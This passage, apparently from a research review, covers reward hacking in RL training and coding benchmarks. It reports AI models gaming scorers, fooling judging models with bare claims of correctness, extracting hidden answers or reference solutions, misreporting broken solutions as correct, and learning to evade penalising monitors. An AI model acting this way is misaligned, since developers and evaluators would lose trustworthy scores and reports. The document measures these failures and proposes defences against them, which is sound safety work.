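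EleutherAI warns that this test was too easy. Fine-tuning on exploits gives a much smoother learning curve than reinforcement learning, where the model has to find the exploits itself. Eight of the ten unlearned cases also came from control models trained on unrelated data, so classifying them by slope only required distinguishing a model trained to exploit from models that were not.

The other two unlearned cases came from the model trained on exploits, and they are the more relevant test. Ranking by slope placed both below that model's six learned cases, but a random ordering would do this one time in 28. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the method would work within a single reinforcement learning run.

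### Early exploits can be accidental

The low estimates have another likely cause. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind the exploits it had found by ordinary sampling, looking for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". The reasoning contained no such word for 35 of 56 exploits at checkpoint 15, but for only 32 of 192 at checkpoint 44.

Most of the early exploits therefore looked accidental. The model reasoned about the problem normally and produced code that happened to pass the vulnerable verifier. The prefilled openings encouraged deliberate exploits, so they missed the most common kind. A word search is a crude test, because a model could plan an exploit without using any of these words, but the change between the two checkpoints is large.

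Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, give an example of a similar change during reinforcement learning. They trained programming models with a test suite that had three known flaws. At step 40, a model used one of the flaws to pass and wrote that its solution was correct. At step 140, it used the same flaw but wrote that its answer didn't solve the problem and would pass the tests anyway.

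Beigi and colleagues also questioned the model at successive checkpoints. They showed it a task and a proposed solution, then asked whether the solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might pass without being correct. The model's scores on these questions rose before exploits became common. Checkpoints with high scores but few visible exploits were followed by high exploit rates. These scores could give a developer early warning, but only after training has begun.

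A monitor that looks only for stated intentions to cheat would miss many of the first exploits, although training would still reinforce them.

### Predicting which shortcut comes first

If a scorer has several flaws, a developer may want to know which one the model will exploit first. For a shortcut to spread, the model has to produce it and the scorer has to accept it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, combine the two conditions in a measure called exposure:

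exposure = *N* × *p* × *a*

where *N* is the number of rollouts in a training step, *p* is the share of the starting model's responses that use the shortcut, and *a* is the share of those that the scorer accepts. Exposure is the number of rewarded exploits to expect per step at the start of training.

Lyu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on mathematics problems, with a second language model judging its answers against the correct ones. They studied 14 known patterns that can fool such judges without any mathematical work, such as a bare claim that the answer is correct. These patterns appeared in only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model, so they fine-tuned it on a mixture of correct solutions and planted examples of the patterns, varying how often each one appeared.

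They then ran GRPO for 300 steps with 256 rollouts per step. They counted a shortcut as taking off once its share of answers to test problems had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. A shortcut took off in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first to do so had the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the first shortcut to take off in six of those 12 runs, and the model's starting rate alone identified it in two.

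In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns and recorded their predictions before training. The table shows one of these runs.

| Pattern | Share of starting responses | Accepted by the judge | Exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim that an advanced method gave the right answer | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 |
| Claim that the answer can be proven, without a proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 |

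Exposure predicted that the model would learn the claim of an advanced method. Use of that claim rose sharply at step 60, within the predicted range of 44 to 153. The predicted shortcut and range were both right in all six runs. An auditor who tested only the judge would have worried most about the claim of proof.

Exposure is less useful for predicting what happens next. In another run with the same two patterns, the claim of proof took off 20 steps after the other pattern and had replaced it by step 300. Once most responses use one shortcut, a second can gain on it if the judge accepts the second more often. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the leading shortcut in two runs, another took off in each, with delays of only 10 and 20 steps.

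Their timing formula also shows why the earlier figure of 3,000 exploits in a million rollouts is too low. In the main runs, the number of steps before the first shortcut took off was about 280 divided by the exposure. If an auditor finds no exploit in 1,000 rollouts, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, with 256 rollouts per step and a scorer that always accepts the exploit, the exposure would be 0.77. The formula then predicts that the exploit will take off around step 370, less than a tenth of the way through the million rollouts.

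About 10,000 clean rollouts would move the predicted step past the end of the run. These figures are rough because no shortcut in the main runs took off with an exposure below 1.92, and the formula might not hold below that.

Whether a shortcut becomes common also depends on task difficulty. Every shortcut that became common did so on problems the original model had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. On easier problems, shortcuts stayed rare even at an exposure of 9.4, because GRPO gives a passing attempt much less weight when most of the others in its group also pass. An auditor should therefore measure the starting rate on the harder tasks and be wary of applying the formula to easy ones.

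The experiments used one small model and short patterns that a program could recognise. They are good evidence that known shortcuts of this kind can be ranked by exposure, but an agent's exploit may involve many steps and take many forms, which makes its starting rate harder to measure.

### Simulating a training run

Developers can also change the training recipe, which includes the order of the tasks, the number of rollouts per task and the learning rate. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) introduces a simulator that predicts when a model would start hacking under a given recipe, before anyone trains a model with it. The main experiments use LeetCode problems with the replaceable checking function described earlier.

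SimHack works in five steps:

1. Sample the untrained model on every problem and estimate the probabilities that it will solve the problem correctly, exploit the flaw, or do neither.
2. Take the problems planned for the next training step and draw simulated outcomes from these probabilities.
3. Give each outcome an advantage, as GRPO would.
4. Use the advantages to update the probabilities for all problems, including those that weren't in this step.
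5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the end of the planned run. Then repeat the whole simulation 100 times to get a range of possible onsets.

The simulator has to learn how to make the update in step 4. For each problem, it tracks the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of an exploit and the probability of doing neither. It does the same for correct solutions. Let Δ be the change in one of these logarithms since training began. Apart from a term that smooths the updates,

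new Δ = Δ + η(*A*Δ + *b*)

where η follows the learning rate, and *A* and *b* depend on the simulated outcomes. The *A* term strengthens or weakens a change that has already started. The *b* term can start a change, so an exploit on one problem can make exploits more likely on others. Deng and colleagues fit the parameters behind *A* and *b* to the records of real training runs, called reference runs.

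For example, suppose a model exploits a problem 0.1% of the time and solves it correctly 1% of the time. If Δ for the exploit rises from 0 to 2, the ratio of exploits to attempts that do neither grows by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4, and the exploit rate rises to about 0.7%.

The researchers collected 325 training runs with 33 recipes, which took about 9,000 GPU hours. In the main test, they fitted the SimHack simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and predicted the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model. They tested it on eight held-out recipes, with ten real runs of each.

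| Method | Average error in the median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean the method ordered all the recipes correctly. For the comparison in the last row, the researchers used five of the ten real runs to predict the median of the other five. SimHack did better than this, which shows how much the onset varies between identical runs.

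The average error includes one recipe, with a lower learning rate, on which both methods had an error of exactly zero. Its runs probably never reached the onset. Deng and colleagues assign the final training step to such runs, which would explain the zero error. Without this recipe, the average errors are 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the real runs.

SimHack's advantage almost disappears for early onsets. A cautious developer might want to know the step by which one run in five will have reached the onset. On a measure that penalises late predictions of this step more than early ones, SimHack's average loss was 0.079, compared with 0.083 for the five real runs.

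Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose a curriculum, the order in which a model trains on the problems. They designed several curricula to delay exploits and selected the four that did best in simulation. In real training, the onset of exploits came 96.6% later on average with these four than with four ordinary curricula. The share of correct solutions before the onset was also 4.7% higher in relative terms. They didn't train models on the rejected designs, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from the simulator's selection rather than the designs themselves.

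### Does the starting rate determine the onset?

Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher exploit rate before training could take longer to reach the onset. They contrast this with Jessica Li's earlier experiments at Prime Intellect, in which rewarded words that were more common before training generally spread sooner.

The results don't conflict, because Li changed only the rewarded word and kept the model, prompt and recipe the same, while Deng and colleagues compared different starting models and recipes. Li's results on task difficulty also show that the starting rate alone isn't enough to estimate which shortcuts a model would learn.

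Even the system prompt affected how soon a model learned to use the rewarded word. When that word was "silver", a model with one billion parameters started using it regularly at step 64 with no system prompt, at step 41 when the prompt told it not to write about metals, and at step 51 when the prompt allowed it to optimise for any scoring pattern. In a model with three billion parameters, the ban again brought this forward, from step 66 to step 53, but with permission the model didn't start using the word regularly within 100 steps. The prompts may also have changed how often the models used "silver" before training, which Prime Intellect doesn't report.

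In Prime Intellect's results, each doubling of the starting rate brought the onset forward by about 3 steps between 1.56% and 7.81%, but by about 15 steps between 0.47% and 1.56%. This suggests that the relationship gets steeper at low rates, although Prime Intellect says it flattens below about 1%. A steeper relationship better fits the timing formula of Lyu and colleagues, in which halving the exposure roughly doubles the wait. The lowest rates come from only a few stories, so neither pattern is certain.

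The studies suggest comparing shortcuts within one planned run by multiplying each shortcut's starting rate by the scorer's acceptance rate for it. Starting rates are a poor basis for comparing different models or training recipes.

### When a small training run is the better test

All these forecasts work only for shortcuts that someone already knows about and can detect. If a model finds a new shortcut that passes the scorer and the detector misses, SimHack will record the result as a correct solution. The simulator also needs reference runs on the same problems with the same flaw, which a developer with a new benchmark won't have.

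SimHack may also need more compute than it first appears to. Its ten reference runs took about 133 GPU hours, while one run of the larger model took about 49. Deng and colleagues also sampled 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems before training. These roughly one million responses are about 20 times the number of rollouts in an average run of the larger model, and they don't report how much compute the sampling took. The simulator makes most sense for a developer who wants to compare many recipes, or whose planned run needs a great deal of compute.

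With only one or two training recipes, it is simpler to run a small version of the training and see which shortcuts the model learns. This can also reveal flaws that nobody has listed. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents in changing environments, used its verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning. On search tasks, the agent learned to produce output that overwhelmed the judging model, which then accepted wrong results. *Gaia2* added a check on the style of the output, and further runs no longer had this problem.

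In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and evaluated models at a smaller scale to assess their behaviour.

To notice an exploit, a developer can also score the attempts with a stricter test that isn't used to reward the model. If the ordinary score rises while the stricter one doesn't, the model may have found a shortcut, even if nobody knows what it is. The developer then has to read some of the attempts, because the gap can have other causes. In EleutherAI's reinforcement learning runs, for instance, much of the gap came from genuine but faulty solutions that passed incomplete tests.

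An auditor can run a trial with even fewer resources by optimising the prompt and leaving the model unchanged. Biddulph and Carroll used GEPA, a method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the instructions to earn more reward. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* explains that any strategy GEPA learns has to appear in those instructions. In environments with exploitable rewards, the optimised prompts described the exploits in plain language. This could help an auditor find deliberate strategies, but it would probably miss accidental exploits, which don't need instructions.

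A trial run that develops no exploits is weaker evidence than one that does. If five runs with different random seeds all develop none, the 95% upper bound on the chance that another run would develop one is still 45%. The model may also be too small to find the shortcut, or the run too short. Lyu and colleagues saw no sharp rise in the use of any shortcut during three 300-step control runs without planted examples, but with planted examples and the same judge, use of a shortcut rose sharply in all three runs.

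A developer can make the trial more demanding by using harder tasks, more rollouts per task, or a model closer in size to the final one. Adding examples of a known shortcut to the fine-tuning data also helps, since about 1% was enough for several models in *Countdown-Code*. A run with these examples can show whether the scorer will reinforce the shortcut, but the developer still has to measure the original model's exploit rate to judge how soon that model might find it unaided.

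## Repairing, reporting or retiring a flawed benchmark

When an audit or a trial run reveals a shortcut, the benchmark's maintainers have to decide what to do about the affected tasks and any published scores. The table lists the main choices, which they can combine.

| Choice | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repair the task or its tests | The flaw is local, and correct solutions exist to test the repair | A faulty repair rejects correct work |
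| Drop the task | A repair would cost more than the task is worth | The remaining tasks may test a different mix of skills |
| Isolate the scorer | The agent can alter the evidence the scorer relies on | Weak tests stay weak |
| Report adjusted scores | Results already exist, with full records of the attempts | Someone has to recognise each use of the shortcut |
| Retire the benchmark | Flaws are widespread, or models have memorised the answers | Comparisons with older results end |

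Dropping tasks is easiest in a training set, where scores don't need to stay comparable. In a benchmark, it can change what the score measures. For example, pruning VSI-Bench removed most of its medium-difficulty direction questions but hardly any of the easy ones.

### Rejecting correct work and rewarding wrong work

The choice between repairing, reporting and retiring a flawed benchmark depends partly on whether its scorer rejects correct work or rewards wrong work. An audit designed to find one error can easily miss the other.

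OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and 82 (59.4%) had serious flaws. In 49 of these, the tests required details that the issue didn't mention, such as a function with a particular name. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features that the task didn't describe. One such task described only one of the three issues that the original pull request had fixed. The remaining seven problems had miscellaneous faults.

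The 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and OpenAI didn't audit the rest. Choosing problems that a model often fails works well for finding tests that reject correct work, but it is likely to miss tests that accept wrong work, because models tend to pass those.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for tests that accept wrong solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote deliberately wrong patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and at least one wrong patch passed the existing tests on 14 of them. A patch from the first round passed on nine of those tasks, while the other five took further attempts in which the model had seen why its earlier patches failed. The tasks came from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, so the rate could be quite different in the others.

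Rajan also examined results from 134 published submissions to the benchmark. After adjustment for human ratings of difficulty, their pass rate was 14.1 percentage points higher on the 14 exploitable tasks than on the other 35. Weak tests would produce such a gap by letting wrong patches through. But the 14 tasks may also be easier in ways the ratings miss, and the large number of submissions can't rule this out because they all attempted the same 49 tasks.

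OpenAI later audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. After agents investigated, a researcher made the final decision and classed 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken, while a separate group of engineers classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. The blog post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* reports another audit of the whole set and puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%.

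Only a minority of the broken tasks mainly reward wrong work. The agents judged tests that accept incomplete solutions to be the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers put the figure at 9.4%. Most of the other flaws, such as overly strict tests and vague or misleading instructions, make it harder for honest work to pass.

Such flaws would normally make scores too low, but they can also favour models that take shortcuts. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks were broken, the top model must have passed at least a third of them, because a model that failed them all could score at most 70%. Some of these passes may come from weak tests or lucky guesses, but others may come from copying or remembering the original fix.

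OpenAI found signs of memorization on SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter that the issue didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned the later software release that introduced that parameter. Tests that require unstated details favor models that already know the answer.

### Why a repair needs its own check

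The obvious repair for tests that accept wrong patches is to add more tests. Rajan tried to automate this for 11 tasks by having a language model write new tests to reject the wrong patches. A judging model then voted three times on whether each test would succeed. According to those votes, the procedure repaired 10 of the 11 tasks.

Rajan then ran a sample of eight approved tests on the benchmark's own reference solutions. Six failed, one couldn't run in the project's test file, and only one worked as intended. One faulty test expected a function to decode HTML text, though the function is meant to encode it. The judge had considered what each test was meant to check but had not noticed errors in the tests themselves.

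In a second version of the procedure, every new test had to pass on the reference solution before going to the judge. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed. The procedure discarded and replaced these, and eventually repaired 9 of the 11 tasks. Rajan estimates that it would have repaired only 3 without the replacements.

If the 65 faulty tests had gone into the benchmark, they would have rejected a correct fix. Overly strict tests like these can leave a shortcut as the only way to pass.

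The count of nine repaired tasks may still be too high. The new tests passed on the reference solution, but the only evidence that they would fail on the wrong patches was the judging model's output. Running each test on the wrong patch would show whether it fails. A test can also accept the reference solution while rejecting other correct solutions, which is the flaw OpenAI found most often in SWE-bench Verified.

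Rajan's method of choosing tasks for repair also has a weakness, because exploitability counted for only 30% of each task's overall quality score. Of the 50 tasks scored, 38 were marked to keep, 11 to repair, and one to drop. Since 14 tasks had accepted wrong patches, at least two of these must have been among the 38 to keep. A maintainer who wants to remove shortcuts should treat a working exploit as sufficient reason for repair, however good the task is otherwise.

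### Isolating the scorer and repairing what remains

If an agent can change the test results, adding tests won't help until the scorer runs somewhere the agent can't reach. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, begin by moving the scorer into a separate environment and copying over only the files it needs from the agent's work. One language model then attacks the scorer while reading its code, and another repairs it. They accept a repair only if it passes three checks:

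- A review finds that the repair hasn't removed or weakened a real requirement.
- All the known honest solutions still pass.
- A model that has seen neither the scorer's code nor the reference solution can still complete the task.

The third check matters because a repaired scorer might accept only solutions that resemble the known ones.

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than the one that made the repairs. Opus 5 made three attempts at each task, first to solve it and then, in separate runs, to cheat. The second column gives the share of tasks it passed at least once when trying to solve them, and the last two give the share of attacks that succeeded.

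| Version of the tasks | Tasks passed | Successful attacks, scorer's code hidden | Successful attacks, scorer's code visible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 96.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Scorer isolated | 99.0% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| One repair, with checks | 98.0% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| One repair, without checks | 88.2% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
| Repeated repairs, with checks | 98.0% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

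Isolation stopped more than half of the attacks when the attacker couldn't see the scorer's code, but it made little difference when the attacker could. On one task, the system still copied the agent's whole working folder into the new environment, so the agent could replace the real tests with its own. The next repair copied only the solution file.

Counting only blocked attacks can mislead a maintainer. The single repair without checks blocked more attacks than the one with checks, but it reduced the share of tasks that Opus 5 could pass from 99.0% to 88.2%. Some of the lost passes may have used shortcuts, since these figures count every pass in ordinary runs. Faulty repairs are the more likely cause, because the repeated repairs blocked even more attacks and kept the share at 98.0%.

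Even after the repeated repairs, 63.1% of attacks succeeded when the attacker could read the scorer's code. As in BenchJack's repair loop, closing one shortcut often left others open. Hiding the code helps, but an agent can sometimes infer from the task and its results what the scorer checks.

Developers who train on such tasks can also screen each attempt after the model makes it. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a coding model, describes excluding confirmed cases of reward hacking from the training data.

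### Adjusting a score that people have already published

Repairing a benchmark doesn't correct old results. If records of the attempts still exist, an evaluator can recalculate the score, but the new score depends on how the evaluator treats passes that used a shortcut.

Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks, 60 of which have a known shortcut. A model passes 45 of those 60, using the shortcut each time, and 65 of the other 140, for a total of 110.

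| Treatment of the shortcut | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count shortcut passes as successes | 110/200 | 55% |
| Count shortcut passes as failures | 65/200 | 32.5% |
| Leave out the attempts that used the shortcut | 65/155 | 41.9% |
| Leave out all 60 exploitable tasks | 65/140 | 46.4% |

The 32.5% is a fair measure of the share of tasks the model completed as intended. It may understate what the model can do, because the model might have solved some of the 45 tasks as intended if the shortcut had not been there.

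The 46.4% score estimates the model's ability on the other 140 tasks. It would apply to the whole benchmark only if the 60 exploitable tasks were equally difficult. If they are harder, 46.4% is too high for the whole benchmark. The score is also a little less precise than one from all 200 tasks, with a 95% margin of error of about 8 points instead of 7.

Another disadvantage of leaving out individual attempts is that each model is then scored on a different set of tasks, which depends on its own behaviour. If a model used shortcuts on the hardest tasks, those tasks would be left out of its score, and the score would rise relative to that of a model that tried them without shortcuts and failed.

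The methods also need different information. To count shortcut passes as failures, reviewers have to recognise every one of them. If they noticed only 36 of the 45, they would report 37% instead of 32.5%. To leave out the exploitable tasks, an evaluator needs to know only which tasks have the shortcut, not which attempts used it, so this method is more suitable when transcripts are missing or hard to interpret.

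An evaluator should publish the original score, the number of passes that used a shortcut, and at least one adjusted score with the rule used to calculate it. If the decision is important enough, it is better to repair the tasks and run the model again, since recalculating the score cannot determine how the model would have done without the shortcut.

### Three time horizons for one model

The choice of method can matter far more than in this example. METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

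| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same set of attempts. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval in the second row is so wide.

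METR normally counts cheating as failure, but the model cheated so much on the informative tasks that recalculating the score was not enough, and METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded instead that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and the long-term trend in AI progress.

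### Whether instructions help

An evaluator who can't repair a benchmark before the next run could tell the agent not to cheat. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested this on 23 hacking challenges from Cybench. They ran 22 models with internet access under three prompts, once per task. They identified cheating by combining a judging model, an automated search for suspicious commands and human review.

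| Prompt | Tasks with a cheating attempt | Passes that involved cheating | Tasks passed without cheating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No instruction about cheating | 33.0% | 78 of 210 (37.1%) | 26.1% |
| Told not to look up the answer | 18.6% | 30 of 204 (14.7%) | 36.0% |
| Given a list of banned actions and a threat of automatic failure | 8.5% | 11 of 185 (5.9%) | 34.4% |

(The middle row leaves out one model, which ended most of its attempts without doing anything.)

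Cheating fell sharply when the prompt forbade it, and the models passed more tasks honestly. In the runs without an instruction, counting cheated passes as failures gave an average of 26.1%, about 10 points below what the same models achieved honestly when cheating was forbidden. This is direct evidence that a score adjusted this way can understate a model's ability.

The 33.0% needs some care because agents given no instruction had a web search tool and no rule against looking up published solutions, so some of what Kouremetis and colleagues counted as cheating was not clearly forbidden. This may partly explain why the rate is so much higher than the 0.3% of Cybench attempts that CAISI recorded as successful cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues also counted unsuccessful attempts to cheat.

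Eight models still passed at least one task by cheating under the strictest prompt. Cases of searching the web for solutions fell from 161 with no instruction to 25 with the strictest prompt, but cases of searching the test environment for the answer rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that hadn't searched the environment before did so under the strictest prompt.

Individual models responded very differently to the instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 tried to cheat on 65.2% of the tasks without an instruction and on none with the strictest prompt. But with a single attempt per task, a difference of up to four tasks out of 23 could easily be chance. The study is therefore much better evidence about the average effect than about most individual models.

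Adding an instruction takes almost no effort, so an evaluator has little reason to leave it out. But it doesn't make the benchmark safe to train on, because the scorer still rewards any attempt that ignores the instruction and passes.

### When to retire a benchmark

Repairing a benchmark's tests leaves some problems in place, such as models having memorized its tasks or solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 partly because of faulty tests, but also because every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks.

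OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. Within eight months, the best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already dropped it from its rankings because some models were copying solutions from project histories, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports.

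The replacement kept much of the original design, including its reliance on tests that programmers wrote to check one particular change. Such tests often check for details of that change that other correct solutions wouldn't share. OpenAI now hopes that experienced developers will write new benchmarks for testing models. This should make the tests fairer, but an agent could still exploit a shared environment or find a leaked answer, so a new benchmark needs an audit before anyone recommends it.

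Retiring a benchmark deprives researchers of a common measure of progress over several years. Retirement is easiest to justify when a repair would replace so many tasks that the new scores wouldn't be comparable with the old ones anyway.

### Planting shortcuts as a continuing check

A benchmark still in use may contain undiscovered shortcuts, and the ordinary training record won't necessarily show when a model starts to use them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that if the scorer is the only source of information about correctness, even a complete record of prompts, responses and verdicts can't show which accepted answers are correct.

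One way to get independent information is to plant a shortcut and automatically record whether an agent uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) does this with text-based games such as Wordle. A layer of software between the agent and the game handled every action and gave the agent access to some files. In some games, one file contained the solution, and in others the files showed a bug in the game's code that the agent could exploit. The software recorded any use of these shortcuts, so nobody had to judge a transcript.

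Across 12 models, the average rate of shortcut use was 17.2%, measured over series of three games. In single-player games, the rate was 12.7% for the hidden solution and 34.8% for the bug. In a separate test of ten consecutive Wordle games, a model that had used the shortcut once almost always used it again. Models took shortcuts more often in harder games. Forbidding shortcuts reduced the rate, but not to zero.

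In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, a later study, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the method to 89 programming and computing tasks. They placed the reference solution and the tests in a folder that the agent could open, and a program recorded any access to those files. The table gives the share of tasks on which each model opened or changed the files. The general warning says that the environment may contain a vulnerability and that the agent should avoid it.

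| Model | No warning | General warning | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

For the first four models, the general warning roughly halved the rate and a specific ban almost eliminated it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose after the general warning, but with one attempt per task, the rise could be chance. An evaluator who doesn't know the shortcuts can give only a general warning, so results from prompts that name the forbidden action overstate how well a warning would prevent unknown shortcuts.

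Opening the files is not always dishonest. A note in the folder described the files but didn't forbid agents to read them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 used the reference solution, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without it. The automatic record reliably shows that an agent opened the files, but not whether the agent thought this was allowed.

Like CheatBench, the method measures only the use of planted shortcuts. Roth and colleagues tested four of the five models on two other reward-hacking benchmarks. The models cheated in 78–100% of tasks on the first and at most 2% on the second. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often of the four but cheated least on the first benchmark. A low rate for one planted shortcut is therefore weak evidence about others, so a developer should plant several kinds. By the earlier rule for clean samples, a model that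 never opens the files in 89 tasks could still have a true rate of about 3%.

A developer could set aside some tasks with planted shortcuts and test each new checkpoint on them. A rise in shortcut use would be a reason to stop and read transcripts from ordinary training. The planted tasks should stay out of training, because an attempt that copied the planted solution would pass and earn reward. Penalising such attempts carries a different risk. Wong and Engels (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that models can learn to evade even highly accurate monitors when training penalises what the monitors catch.

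Neither study of planted shortcuts tested this use during training. It is unclear how early a rise on the planted tasks would appear, or whether one would appear at all if the model had learned a very different shortcut.
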